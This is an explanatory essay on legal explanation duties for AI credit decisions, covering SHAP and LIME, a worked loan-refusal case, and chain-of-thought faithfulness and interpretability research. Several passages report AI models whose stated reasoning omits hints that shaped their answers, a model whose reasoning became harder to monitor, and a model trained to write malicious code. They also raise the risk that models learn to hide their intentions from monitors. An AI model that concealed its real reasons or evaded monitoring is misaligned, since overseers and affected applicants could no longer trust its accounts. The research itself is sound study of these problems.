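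The Commission must also issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26. Article 86 is not on this list, and the standards do not cover it either. Software companies can therefore expect official advice on what to tell banks, but banks may get none on what an explanation to an applicant should contain. The amending regulation also allows more companies to submit simplified technical documentation, which lowers their costs but may give inspectors less information.

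Companies can already use existing tools to explain a model's behaviour. *Responsible AI in Business* (2026), a guide for companies, describes attributions, counterfactuals and surrogates, and ties the need for transparency to the AI Act. *Anthropocentric AI for EU Consumer Lending* (2024) outlines software designed to carry out three paragraphs of Article 18 of the directive, including a layer that produces explanations. Unlike the papers that introduced LIME and SHAP, these two works start from legal duties. This suggests that law now creates demand for explanation tools, although it does not show what companies have bought.

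When a provider builds another company's explanation tool into its own system, Article 25 requires the two to agree in writing on the information and assistance that the supplier will give. The amending regulation lets authorities fine companies that break this rule. But the rule exempts suppliers of free, open-source tools, such as the standard SHAP and LIME packages, so a provider that uses those packages has to check for itself what they compute.

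*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes documents called Explanation Cards and argues that they could help providers meet Article 13. For example, a card that named the baseline and the version of SHAP would help a bank interpret its SHAP values, though the bank would still need evidence that those values were accurate.

### Scoring explanation methods against the Act

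*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* compares ten post-hoc methods. The researchers, who included a legal expert, started from 30 recent surveys covering more than 100 methods and focused on those cited by at least ten of the surveys. They scored each method from 1 to 5 on seven properties grouped under faithfulness, robustness and complexity. ChatGPT drafted the scores, and the researchers then reviewed them against the literature and changed every one.

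They also decided which properties each article of the Act requires. Article 86 does not mention faithfulness or stability, so this step depends on legal interpretation. They concluded that an explanation under Article 86 must include the inputs that influenced the output and no others, stay stable between similar cases, and be short. They treated resistance to deliberate manipulation as partly required. The score of method a under article r is

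$$S(a,r) = \frac{1}{|R_r|}\sum_{p \in R_r} \frac{\sum_{s \in p}\lambda_s\,\mathrm{Score}(a,s)}{\sum_{s \in p}\lambda_s}$$

Here R is the set of groups that the article requires, p is one of those groups and s is a required property within it. Score is the method's mark divided by 5. The weight λ is 1 for a mandatory property, 0.75 for a preferable one and 0.5 for a partly required one. The formula averages the marks within each group and then averages the groups. It excludes methods that give the wrong kind of explanation, such as one that describes only the whole model when the article requires an explanation of a single decision.

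For Article 86, the published marks lead to these results for five of the methods:

| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors (short if-then rules) | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP (rules guided by SHAP) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| DiCE (several counterfactuals) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

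SHAP also ranks first for Articles 13 and 14, with 0.84, and for Article 11, with 0.76. The rankings did not change when the researchers varied the legal weights by up to 0.2, but this check did not test the marks, which matter more. If SHAP's two marks for faithfulness under Article 86 fell from 5 to 3, its overall score would drop to 0.67, slightly below that of Anchors.

Those two marks are open to doubt. A 5 means SHAP identifies all the inputs that influence the output and no others, but the conditional version can include inputs the model does not use, and even exact values can rank irrelevant inputs above relevant ones. The researchers gave the 5s for exact values and acknowledge that approximations such as Kernel SHAP can be less faithful. A bank that uses a quick approximation therefore cannot assume the marks apply to its explanations.

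The researchers note that the scores are meaningful only relative to the other methods in the study, and that a high score does not prove compliance. They also left out readable models used to make decisions directly, so the ranking does not show whether a scorecard would meet the Act's requirements better than a complex model with SHAP.

Günther and colleagues doubt that current methods for explaining single cases could be appropriate under the Act. They test whether an explanation is informative, and SHAP values can fail that test when the model may be very complex. A method can therefore rank first among the ten in the scoring study and still fail. The scoring study is more useful to a provider that has already decided to use a post-hoc tool, while the proof helps a provider decide whether to rely on one at all.

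The failure matters more for some of the bank's duties than for others. It may matter little to an applicant who asks under Article 86 for the main elements of the decision to refuse her credit. But a loan officer who oversees hundreds of decisions under Article 14 has to recognise when the model is likely to be wrong, and isolated SHAP values may not help with that.

*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) argues more generally that the Act implicitly requires people to be able to contest decisions, and that post-hoc methods cannot make this possible because someone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging only an approximation of the model. This is a good reason not to treat the explanation as the final evidence, but a challenge can still succeed. An applicant can use even an imperfect explanation to find a wrong entry in her file, and the bank can then correct it and rerun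 the model.

### One refused loan

Suppose that in March 2028 a bank refuses a woman an €8,000 loan. The bank uses a complex credit model that a software company first sold in January 2028, so the exemption for older systems does not apply. The model rates her as too risky, and a loan officer reads her file and agrees. The AI Act and the directive then require these documents:

| Document | From | To | Legal basis | Date |
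|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Software company | Authorities | AI Act, Article 11 and Annex IV | 2 December 2027 |
| Declaration of conformity and entry in the EU database | Software company | Authorities and the public | AI Act, Article 16 | 2 December 2027 |
| Instructions for use, including oversight measures | Software company | Bank | AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | 2 December 2027 |
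| Assessment of the effects on fundamental rights | Bank | Authority | AI Act, Article 27 | 2 December 2027 |
| Record of its procedures and the information it used | Bank | Its own files | Directive, Article 18(4) | 20 November 2026 |
| Notice that a high-risk AI system is in use | Bank | Applicant | AI Act, Article 26(11) | 2 December 2027 |
| Notice of the refusal and of how to contest it | Bank | Applicant | Directive, Article 18(9) | 20 November 2026 |
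| Explanation of the credit assessment | Bank | Applicant, on request | Directive, Article 18(8) | 20 November 2026 |
| Explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Bank | Applicant, on request, if other EU law does not already provide it | AI Act, Article 86 | Formally 2 August 2026, in practice probably 2 December 2027 |

If the officer had approved the score without assessing the file, the applicant could also request an explanation under the GDPR. An applicant refused credit in December 2026 would have to rely on the GDPR and her country's law implementing the directive.

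In 2028 the bank writes the explanation but depends on the software company for the numbers. Suppose the software returns SHAP values, and the bank gives the factor with the most negative value as the main reason. The model scores income separately from everything else, adding half a point for every €1,000. The applicant earns €30,000. Her existing debt has a SHAP value of −2 whichever group she is compared with.

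| Baseline | Average income | Share of her income | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants at all banks that use the model | €36,000 | −3 | Income |
| Applicants at her own bank | €26,000 | +2 | Existing debt |

Her income counts against her with one baseline and in her favour with the other. The bank can tell her whom it compared her with only if the software company has disclosed the baseline. Article 13 does not mention baselines, although a bank can hardly interpret a SHAP value without knowing the baseline used.

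If the debt belongs to someone else, the review will help the applicant more than a better-worded explanation, because the officer can delete the entry and run the model again to see whether she passes. But she needs to know that the debt is in her file, and with the wider baseline the bank would have told her only about her income.

The applicant could have more trouble getting an explanation if the bank had bought a score from a credit bureau instead of buying a model. The directive would still require the bank to explain the logic of the assessment, but the bank might know only the score. Under Article 86 of the AI Act, the bank could argue that the bureau was the deployer, because the bureau ran the software and the bank only received the result. The bureau could reply that it had not made the decision.

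## Language models that explain themselves and proposals to require interpretability, 2023 to 2026

A SHAP value is a number, so a bank that relies on one still has to write the applicant a letter. A large language model could both assess the application and write the letter, giving reasons for a refusal in good English at almost no extra cost.

A language model can write out its steps before it answers, which researchers call a chain of thought, or explain its answer afterwards when asked. In both cases the system that made the decision also writes the explanation, whereas LIME and SHAP examine a model from outside. A chain of thought can also be part of the computation, because the model uses that text as input when it generates the rest of its output. That is a reason to expect more faithfulness than from a surrogate model. But a language model is trained on a great deal of human writing,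 including plausible reasons for refusing loans, so it can produce such reasons whether or not they influenced the decision.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) provided the first clear evidence that a model's stated reasoning can be unfaithful. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Turpin and colleagues added a biasing feature to the prompt, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The models' answers shifted towards the suggestion, but their written reasoning did not mention it.

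Suppose a loan officer adds "my manager would refuse this one" to the prompt, and the model switches from approval to refusal. If its explanation includes only income and debts, the applicant gets a plausible letter but doesn't learn why she was refused.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper from the AI company Anthropic, tested reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought. The researchers added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions, including a user's opinion and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged it. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The unfaithful chains, which didn't mention the hint, were longer than the faithful ones, so a long chain is not a sign of faithfulness.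 After further training taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the test in early 2026 with 498 questions on 12 models with publicly available weights. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. This rate depended more on the model's family and training method than on its size. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Final answers are usually shorter, which may explain some of the gap, but they are the part a customer is most likely to see.

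These percentages also depend on what researchers count as an acknowledgement. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young applied three automatic classifiers to the same 10,276 cases. One searched for key phrases, another added a panel of three language models for cases the search missed, and the third used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the hint was a reason for the answer.

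| Model tested | Key phrases | Key phrases and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6% | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5% | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| All 12 models | 74.4% | 82.6% | 69.7% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models when the panel judges and seventh when Claude Sonnet 4 does. Much of the disagreement is about the difference between mentioning a hint and relying on it. If a model writes that a professor suggested option B and then gives unrelated reasons for choosing B, the search counts the response as faithful, but a stricter judge may not.

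### Incomplete or unfaithful

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that a model's failure to mention a hint does not prove its stated reasoning false. A network spreads its computation over many parts at once, so any readable account must leave some of it out. The invented lender's statement about applying at noon was also true but incomplete.

They first repeated the hint test on three fairly small models, and it classified at least 80% of the affected answers as unfaithful. They then replaced the chain of thought in those cases with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings and about 60% in one, so the chain of thought had contributed to those answers even though it did not mention the hint.

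The researchers also gave the models multiple attempts. When the hint came from a supposed professor, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, while the other two stayed below 50%. When the hint was in metadata or marked with black squares, more attempts made little difference.

This is a good reason not to treat the hint test as a complete measure of faithfulness, but it would not help a lender much, because an applicant receives one explanation, not sixteen. If the manager's remark was a principal reason for the refusal, American law does not allow the lender to omit it, even if everything else in the notice is true.

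### Whether the explanations help people predict the model

Hint tests work only while hints can mislead models, so they may become less useful as models improve. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that avoids this problem. A faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. This resembles Günther and colleagues' requirement that an explanation narrow down what the model could be, but researchers can measure the improvement in prediction experimentally.

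The cases came from seven data sets, including ones on heart disease, income and employees likely to resign. A language model first decided a case and explained its decision. Five other models then predicted its decision on a real case that differed in at most two facts, both with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

$$\mathrm{NSG} = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

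Normalized simulatability gain (NSG) measures the share of predictors' errors that an explanation removes when they are predicting a model's decisions. If an explanation raises their accuracy from 70% to 79%, it removes 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, and the score is 0.3. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. Explanations written by the model that made the decision helped more than those written by a different model that had reached the same decision. This suggests that the explanations contain some information about the model that an outside observer lacks.

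Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the new case wrong after reading them. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved. Nothing in the first explanation suggested that sex mattered. In the income data, though, changes in education and occupation were more likely than changes in sex or race to make an explanation misleading.

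These results support self-explanations better than fluency does, but they are averages, so a lender could not tell from them whether a particular applicant's explanation was misleading. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that the same model can give different answers and explanations for the same input, and that asking for an explanation can make its predictions less accurate. If so, a lender could change a decision by asking the model to explain it.

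Companies also use chains of thought to monitor their own models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reports that misbehaviour is harder to detect from the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra than from that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This finding is based largely on tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring.

### Looking inside the network

Mechanistic interpretability studies a model's internal computation instead of the reasons it writes. *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), by Dario Amodei, gives the example of a model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Researchers at Anthropic, the company Amodei runs, traced how an internal representation of Dallas activated one of Texas, which then helped produce "Austin". A feature attribution could show that the word "Dallas" mattered to the answer, but not that the model had used its representation of Texas to reach it.

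Finding such representations is difficult because most single units in a network respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for combinations of units, called features, that each match one concept. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. On that estimate, Anthropic had found at most about 3% of them.

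A more recent method, the Jacobian lens, looks for concepts that a model is ready to put into words. Gurnee and colleagues introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. As a model processes text, each layer updates a long list of numbers for every position in the text. The researchers calculated how a small change to that list affects the final layer, from which the model picks its next word, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts:

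$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here h is the list of numbers, ℓ is the layer, t is a position, and t′ is that position or a later one. Multiplying J by the list at one position, then applying the model's own step for turning numbers into words, ranks the words that the list tends to make the model write, now or later.

The lens is a gradient, like a saliency map, but Gurnee and colleagues tested it by changing the network's internal state. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it. Just before the model answered, "Soccer" ranked high in the lens. When they replaced the part of the internal state that represented soccer with the part for rugby and changed nothing else, the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

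The method partly guarantees that result, because the researchers had chosen these representations for their effect on words. They therefore derived representations of concepts in another way and split each into a part that the lens could describe and a remainder. After they scaled both parts to the same size, swapping the first succeeded in 59% of trials and swapping the remainder in 5%. When the model reports a concept, it therefore seems to draw on the part that the lens can describe. But that part accounted for only 6–7% of the variation in the representations.

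The method can reveal things that a model's text does not. In a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code, the lens showed words such as "secretly" and "trick".

### Doubts about what the researchers have found

Gurnee and colleagues describe the lens as approximate and incomplete. It covers only concepts that match a single word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary, although the researchers have tried extending it to phrases. Its results are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network. The model may also be computing something suspicious that doesn't appear in the lens.

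The faithfulness of a finding is also hard to establish. A swap shows that changing a representation can change the answer, but not that the model normally uses the representation as the researchers describe. The altered network may be in a state that never occurs in practice, like the unrealistic applicants that interventional SHAP can create. Comparing two swaps of equal size reduces this concern but does not remove it. If any large disturbance would change the answer, both swaps should have had a similar effect.

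The results also have to be interpreted, usually by the developer's own staff. A few words such as "secretly" and "trick" can suggest a story about the model's intentions that is plausible but not necessarily true. Outsiders can use the lens on publicly available models, and Hugging Face's explanatory article *J-Space* tries to reproduce a small example on one.

Amodei describes a test in which one team at Anthropic planted a fault in a model and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. This is closer to an auditor's job than the swaps are, because the teams searching did not know what the fault was. But the test does not show how well they would have done without the tools.

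### Who wants to require it

For now, Amodei opposes laws that would require companies to run interpretability tests, because "it's not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do". He supports a lighter requirement that companies publish their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Companies could then learn from each other, and the public could see which ones behaved more responsibly.

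His company would be subject to such a law and also hopes to profit from interpretability, especially in industries that value explanations. He writes that opacity is "literally a legal blocker" in mortgage assessments, where the law requires explanations. He overstates the American rule, which doesn't ban complex models, but his claim shows that an AI company sees existing explanation duties as a source of demand for its research.

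Others have made proposals about chains of thought, which are easier to inspect than a network's internals. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, want developers of the most advanced models to report five things:

- whether qualified outsiders can read the raw chains of thought and check relevant details of the model's design
- how easily a person can follow the reasoning
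- how it scores on a set of faithfulness tests
- what proportion of harmful behaviour the monitoring system misses
- how much better monitors perform when they can read the chain of thought

The faithfulness tests would cover three faults. Hint tests check for reasons made up to fit an answer the model had already reached. Deleting or altering reasoning steps shows whether the model needed them as written. Rewording the steps without changing their meaning can reveal a hidden code, because performance should drop if the model depended on the exact words. Davies and Bearman found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all reported the last of the five items fully and the other four only in part.

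They also summarise two other proposals from 2026. Greenblatt and colleagues want developers to report how much computation their models can do without readable intermediate steps, and to have outsiders verify the figure. Shah and Dragan would require developers that move away from chains of thought to show that their models are still as easy to monitor. According to Fortune (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

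Davies and Bearman call the current disclosures voluntary, and these proposals present their requirements as new. The nearest duty in the EU's rules on automated decisions is in the AI Act, which requires the technical documentation for a high-risk system to cover the system's interpretability. That duty does not require mechanistic methods, so a provider might try to meet it with SHAP.

### What a requirement would encourage

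Requiring interpretability could direct money and attention to a neglected problem. Amodei argues that interpretability gets less attention than new models, although it may matter more. Davies and Bearman argue that each company may hesitate to pay for readable reasoning unless its competitors do the same, and that shared reporting would reassure the companies. Voluntary reporting has limits, as Davies and Bearman acknowledge, since OpenAI disclosed the decline in GPT-6 Astra's monitorability and released the model anyway.

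A requirement introduced now risks rewarding any method that produces a report. Davies and Bearman do not prescribe particular tests, partly because developers could train their models to pass them. But a developer that chooses its own test can also choose its own classifier, which for Qwen3.5-27B could mean reporting 98.9% instead of 68.3%.

Prescribing a test creates a different problem. Zaman and Srivastava warn that developers could train models to mention hints instead of making their reasoning more faithful, which would raise the score without making the explanations more trustworthy. Davies and Bearman describe a similar risk, that a model may learn to hide its intentions without changing its behaviour if developers penalise certain content in its chain of thought.

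Outside access is the hardest of the five proposed items to satisfy with a reassuring document, because an evaluator who can read the raw reasoning and run the model can choose a test the developer did not prepare for. Developers have reasons to resist, since competitors could train their own models on the raw reasoning and it can contain dangerous information. Davies and Bearman would therefore limit access to qualified evaluators, governments and accredited researchers.

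### How far the parallel with LIME, SHAP and saliency maps goes

A refused applicant cannot test a model's stated reasoning, just as she cannot test explanations from the older methods, because she cannot add a hint or rerun the model. The problem may be worse with stated reasoning, because a fluent paragraph looks more like a real account of a decision than a list of numbers does.

Mechanistic interpretability shares some of these problems. The Jacobian lens depends on which texts the researchers average over, much as an attribution depends on its baseline. The lens also gives short, readable results that leave out most of the computation, and there is no agreed way to measure how much is missing.

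The parallel fails in some respects. The readers are mostly specialists who can doubt a result and run another experiment, though this protects them only partly, since many data scientists chose between conflicting attributions by intuition. The researchers also have access to the network's internals, so they do not have to infer its workings from its outputs, as LIME does. An outside inspector has this access only if the developer or the law provides it.

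Researchers can test a claim about an internal representation by changing the representation and checking whether the model behaves as they predicted. A failed prediction would count against the claim, however plausible the claim seemed. Gurnee and colleagues included such interventions in the paper that introduced their lens, whereas sanity checks for saliency maps came five years after the maps. But even a finding that passed every such test would describe a network's internal state, and a lender would still have to turn it into reasons an applicant could use.

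## Why an explanation duty can yield documents without understanding

Critics of explanation duties argue that the duties themselves encourage plausible but unreliable letters, whether a language model or an older tool supplies the reasons. The argument has four premises:

1. The law requires a statement of reasons but sets no test of whether the statement is faithful.
2. The person who receives the statement cannot compare it with the model.
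3. The organisation that chooses the explanation method also pays for it and bears the legal risk.
4. Post-hoc tools work on almost any model at little cost.

If all four are true, organisations will tend to choose convenient tools that give plausible reasons, even if nobody is dishonest. Suppose a lender tries two tools on 1,000 refusals. Tool A names the right main reason for 95% of applicants, but some of the reasons sound odd and 60 people complain. Tool B is right for only 70%, but its reasons sound sensible and 20 people complain. If each complaint costs €200 to handle, tool A costs €12,000 and tool B costs €4,000. The lender sees the complaints, but it doesn't know the tools' accuracy unless it measures it separately. Tool A becomes cheaper only if tool B's extra errors carry an expected penalty above €8,000, such as a €100,000 fine with a probability above 8%.

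### Symbolic compliance

The sociologist Lauren Edelman described a similar process in employment law, often called symbolic compliance. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination by employers but did not specify in detail how to comply. *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), Edelman's study of 346 American organisations, found that many responded by setting up equal opportunity offices and writing anti-discrimination rules. These showed attention to the law but did not necessarily change whom the organisations hired or promoted. Edelman and colleagues later examined 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly accepted such structures as evidence of fair treatment, which meant that employers had helped to define what counted as obeying the law.

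The legal scholar Ari Waldman applied this theory to privacy law in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020). He interviewed people who worked on privacy and described companies that met vague duties with policies, checklists, impact assessments and compliance software, often with little effect on their products. His interviews show how this can happen, but not how common it is.

Explanation duties are similarly vague, but Edelman's theory also predicts that courts will come to accept the paperwork. In Germany, the Wiesbaden court and the Federal Court of Justice instead found that SCHUFA's general information was not enough. But they objected to how little SCHUFA had disclosed and did not test whether its statements were true. It is not yet clear how courts will treat a detailed but unfaithful explanation.

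### Accuracy without a test

*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* argues that rights to explanation in data protection law give weak guarantees because they do not require explanations to be faithful to the model. This is no longer quite true in Europe, where the Court of Justice requires an account of the procedure "actually applied". American creditors must also give reasons that accurately describe the factors they used. These rules require accuracy but do not specify how to measure it.

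Scholars can work out more detailed requirements, as *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) sets out to do for European law. But these requirements bind a lender only if a court, regulator or legislature adopts them.

### What legal experts made of the explanations

*The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether lawyers could use the output of common explanation tools. The researchers trained a random forest on German credit data and invented a bank that used it to refuse loans. They approached about thirty experts on the GDPR and automated decisions. Nine completed a questionnaire in the role of the bank's legal adviser, and the researchers also held six interviews.

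Every participant saw SHAP values for the model as a whole and two of three explanations of a single refusal. The three were SHAP values for the applicant, counterfactuals from DiCE, and a pair of rules from the tool LORE, one for the refusal and one for the opposite result. Each participant judged two refusals, one in which the model had correctly rated the applicant as a high risk and one in which it was wrong.

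The experts generally found the explanations hard to understand, incomplete and unsuitable for checking whether a decision was lawful. Counterfactuals did somewhat better. A small majority of those who saw them thought an applicant could use them to contest the refusal, but not to check whether it was lawful and fair. One expert wrote that the explanation seemed "great to make a customer happy" but did not help assess the risk of discrimination. The experts answered much the same way whether or not the model had been right about the applicant.

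The study was small, most participants were academics from the researchers' own network, and the researchers acknowledge that some questions were leading. They also told participants to assume that the bank's explanations were truthful. The experts still struggled to use the explanations, but the study did not test whether they could spot a false one. An applicant with no legal training would probably find both tasks harder.

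An applicant can check the facts in her file, and if the lender uses a points table and shows it to her, she can add up her own score. But with a complex model, even a specialist may learn little from the explanation alone. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, by Sebastian Bordt and colleagues, compares two models trained on breast cancer data, one that was 96% accurate and one that had learned from random labels. Their SHAP explanations were hard to tell apart.

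### When the explainer and the recipient want different things

Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings from adversarial ones. Engineers who debug a model together all want its explanations to be right, whereas a bank and an applicant who may challenge its decision have opposing interests. The bank would risk losing her trust by misleading her, but that matters less if it sends her one letter and never deals with her again.

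The bank can influence an explanation through its choice of method, settings and reference data, and also through its choice of model. On diabetes data, a linear model and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even for a patient on whom they agreed. Using a typical complex model, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactuals for each person in the German credit data. They then compared boosted decision trees (76% accurate) with a logistic regression (74% accurate). For a typical applicant, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for the trees also worked for the regression. A bank could therefore choose whichever of two similarly accurate models gives more convenient reasons, and those reasons would still be true of the model it used.

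The bank's interests partly match the applicant's. The bank loses business when its model wrongly refuses people who would repay, and it may face a lawsuit if an applicant can prove that the reasons it gave were false. Experts who answered the questionnaire by State and colleagues saw no conflict between the explanations and the bank's interests, although opinions in the interviews were more divided. How strongly a bank is tempted to prefer convenient reasons depends largely on how likely someone is to find out they are wrong.

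### Whether cheap tools decide the matter

State and colleagues report that the standard SHAP package had been downloaded 193 million times by February 2024, compared with 1.5 million for DiCE. These counts include automatic installations and do not show what lenders send to applicants. Still, the experts did not consider SHAP, the far more popular tool, the most useful for contesting a decision.

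A cheap explanation tool makes it easier for lenders to keep a complex model, but they may have other reasons to use a simple one. Łukasz Górski's *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* cites research that found banks tended to prefer simpler models that were accurate enough. This suggests that explanation tools don't always lead to opaque models. But the banks used the models' readability mainly to improve them, not to inform customers. A customer could therefore receive an unhelpful letter even though the bank's staff understood the model.

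### Contesting a decision without understanding the model

A good reply to the critics is that the law may be meant to help people contest decisions rather than understand models. To contest a refusal, an applicant needs accurate facts about herself and the grounds the lender relied on. If her file contains a stranger's debt, she can have it removed without knowing how the model processed it. Ljubiša Metikoš's dissertation on AI in the courts, *Enabling contestation*, likewise treats the right to an explanation as a substantive requirement that safeguards contestation, and argues that courts should prepare for this while developing an AI system.

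Górski wants lenders to justify their decisions instead of explaining their models. He considers technical explanations alone a "regulatory fiction", because a lender can formally comply without giving consumers anything they can use. He distinguishes between how people reach a conclusion and how they defend it. We expect a judge to connect the facts to the law, not to describe which neurons fired as she decided. She also cannot justify a judgment just by saying that an expert witness reached the same conclusion, and Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should meet a similar standard.

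A bank could tell an applicant that her existing repayments take up 45% of her income, that its limit is 40%, and why it set that limit. She could check the percentage, and a court could judge whether the limit was reasonable. A SHAP value of −2 for existing debt would be less useful to both of them.

But a justification can be even easier to invent than an explanation. If the model refused the applicant because she applied at night, the bank could still search her file for a more respectable ground. Górski suggests that language models could help write justifications, with a layer of logical rules to support them. That would also make grounds easier to invent. One safeguard would be to require the bank to apply its stated grounds to everyone. An inspector could then look for people who got loans even though their repayments exceeded 40% of their income.

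### Effects beyond the letter

An explanation duty might also do good by influencing which models lenders choose. The notice duty may have contributed to American lenders' caution about machine learning, though the FinRegLab study could not establish this. If it did, it may have kept some opaque models out of use even while the notices remained vague.

Authorities can also inspect things that the applicant cannot. Górski notes that Article 74(13) of the AI Act gives market surveillance authorities access to source code. Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner who can run the model should ignore the bank's explanations and test the decisions directly. For instance, she could submit pairs of applications that differ only in the hour. Such testing is a strong answer to the worry that nobody can check the model, but it doesn't require any letter to the applicant, and it works only if the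 authority runs the tests.

### A duty with a measurable result

In 1970 the United States Congress gave car makers a different kind of duty. Amendments to the Clean Air Act required new cars of the 1975 model year to emit at least 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons than the 1970 limits allowed. Congress did not specify which technology to use, and no mass-produced car could yet meet these limits. Congress and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) later postponed the full limits, but the interim limits were strict enough that most American cars of the 1975 model year had catalytic converters, which turn exhaust pollutants into less harmful gases.

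The EPA could run a car on rollers and measure its emissions in grams per mile, without relying on the manufacturer's account of how the engine worked. A manufacturer could not legally sell a model that failed, however well it described the engine. The test also measured roughly what Congress cared about, which was pollution.

Explanations have no comparable unit of measurement, partly because the duties to explain serve several purposes that can conflict. A regulator could choose one purpose and measure how well explanations serve it, for example by checking how often correcting the facts stated in an explanation reverses the decision.

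Companies can cheat on measurable results too. In 2015 the EPA accused Volkswagen of using software that detected the official emissions test and turned on full emissions controls only during it. Researchers had found the higher emissions by driving the cars on ordinary roads. A fixed test of explanations would also need checks that companies can't anticipate.

### Proposed repairs

Regulators could require lenders to pass a stated test of faithfulness. The test would have to specify which measure to use, since the existing measures can rank the same explanations differently. An average score can also hide many errors. If a tool gives the right reasons for 95% of 100,000 refused applicants, 5,000 people still receive wrong reasons. Developers can also build a model and its explanations together so that the explanations always look harmless, a problem Günther and colleagues cite. Such explanations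 might pass the test and still hide what an inspector needs to know.

Another proposal is to make an applicant's explanation also cover similar applicants, either through the kind of guarantee that Günther and colleagues describe or by providing explanations for the whole region around her case. But the region may be too small to help her. A guarantee that covers income changes of up to £2,000 is little use if she needs another £10,000 to qualify. Someone also has to check that the guarantee is true. Günther and colleagues conjecture that a model with useful explanations for every case must be simple, and they prove a first version of this. If they are right, strictly enforcing useful explanations would in effect limit how complex a model can be.

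Auditors with access to the model would not have to rely on the lender's account. Bordt and colleagues warn that a thorough audit could require considerable staff and resources, especially if the auditor has to retrain a system that a large team built. Even with the source code and training data, an auditor could not identify a single correct explanation, because a complex model does not have one. She could still test the model for discrimination. But the audit might miss a stranger's debt wrongly recorded in one applicant's file, so applicants would still need a way to see and correct their data.

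The law could instead require readable models for listed uses, perhaps starting with those on the AI Act's high-risk list. Bordt and colleagues conclude that a society unwilling to give organisations any discretion over their explanations has to forbid complex models and favour readable or otherwise constrained ones. They expected readable models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research that had tested this where the two sides' interests conflict.

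*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* argues that a decision tree cannot replace a language model when the task requires reading documents. It proposes that the language model extract the facts and that a Bayesian network, a diagram of stated probabilities and dependencies, do the reasoning. A benefit applicant could then challenge a particular step in that reasoning. But the language model could still misread her employment record before the network receives it, and the paper treats translating text into the network's variables as an unsolved problem.
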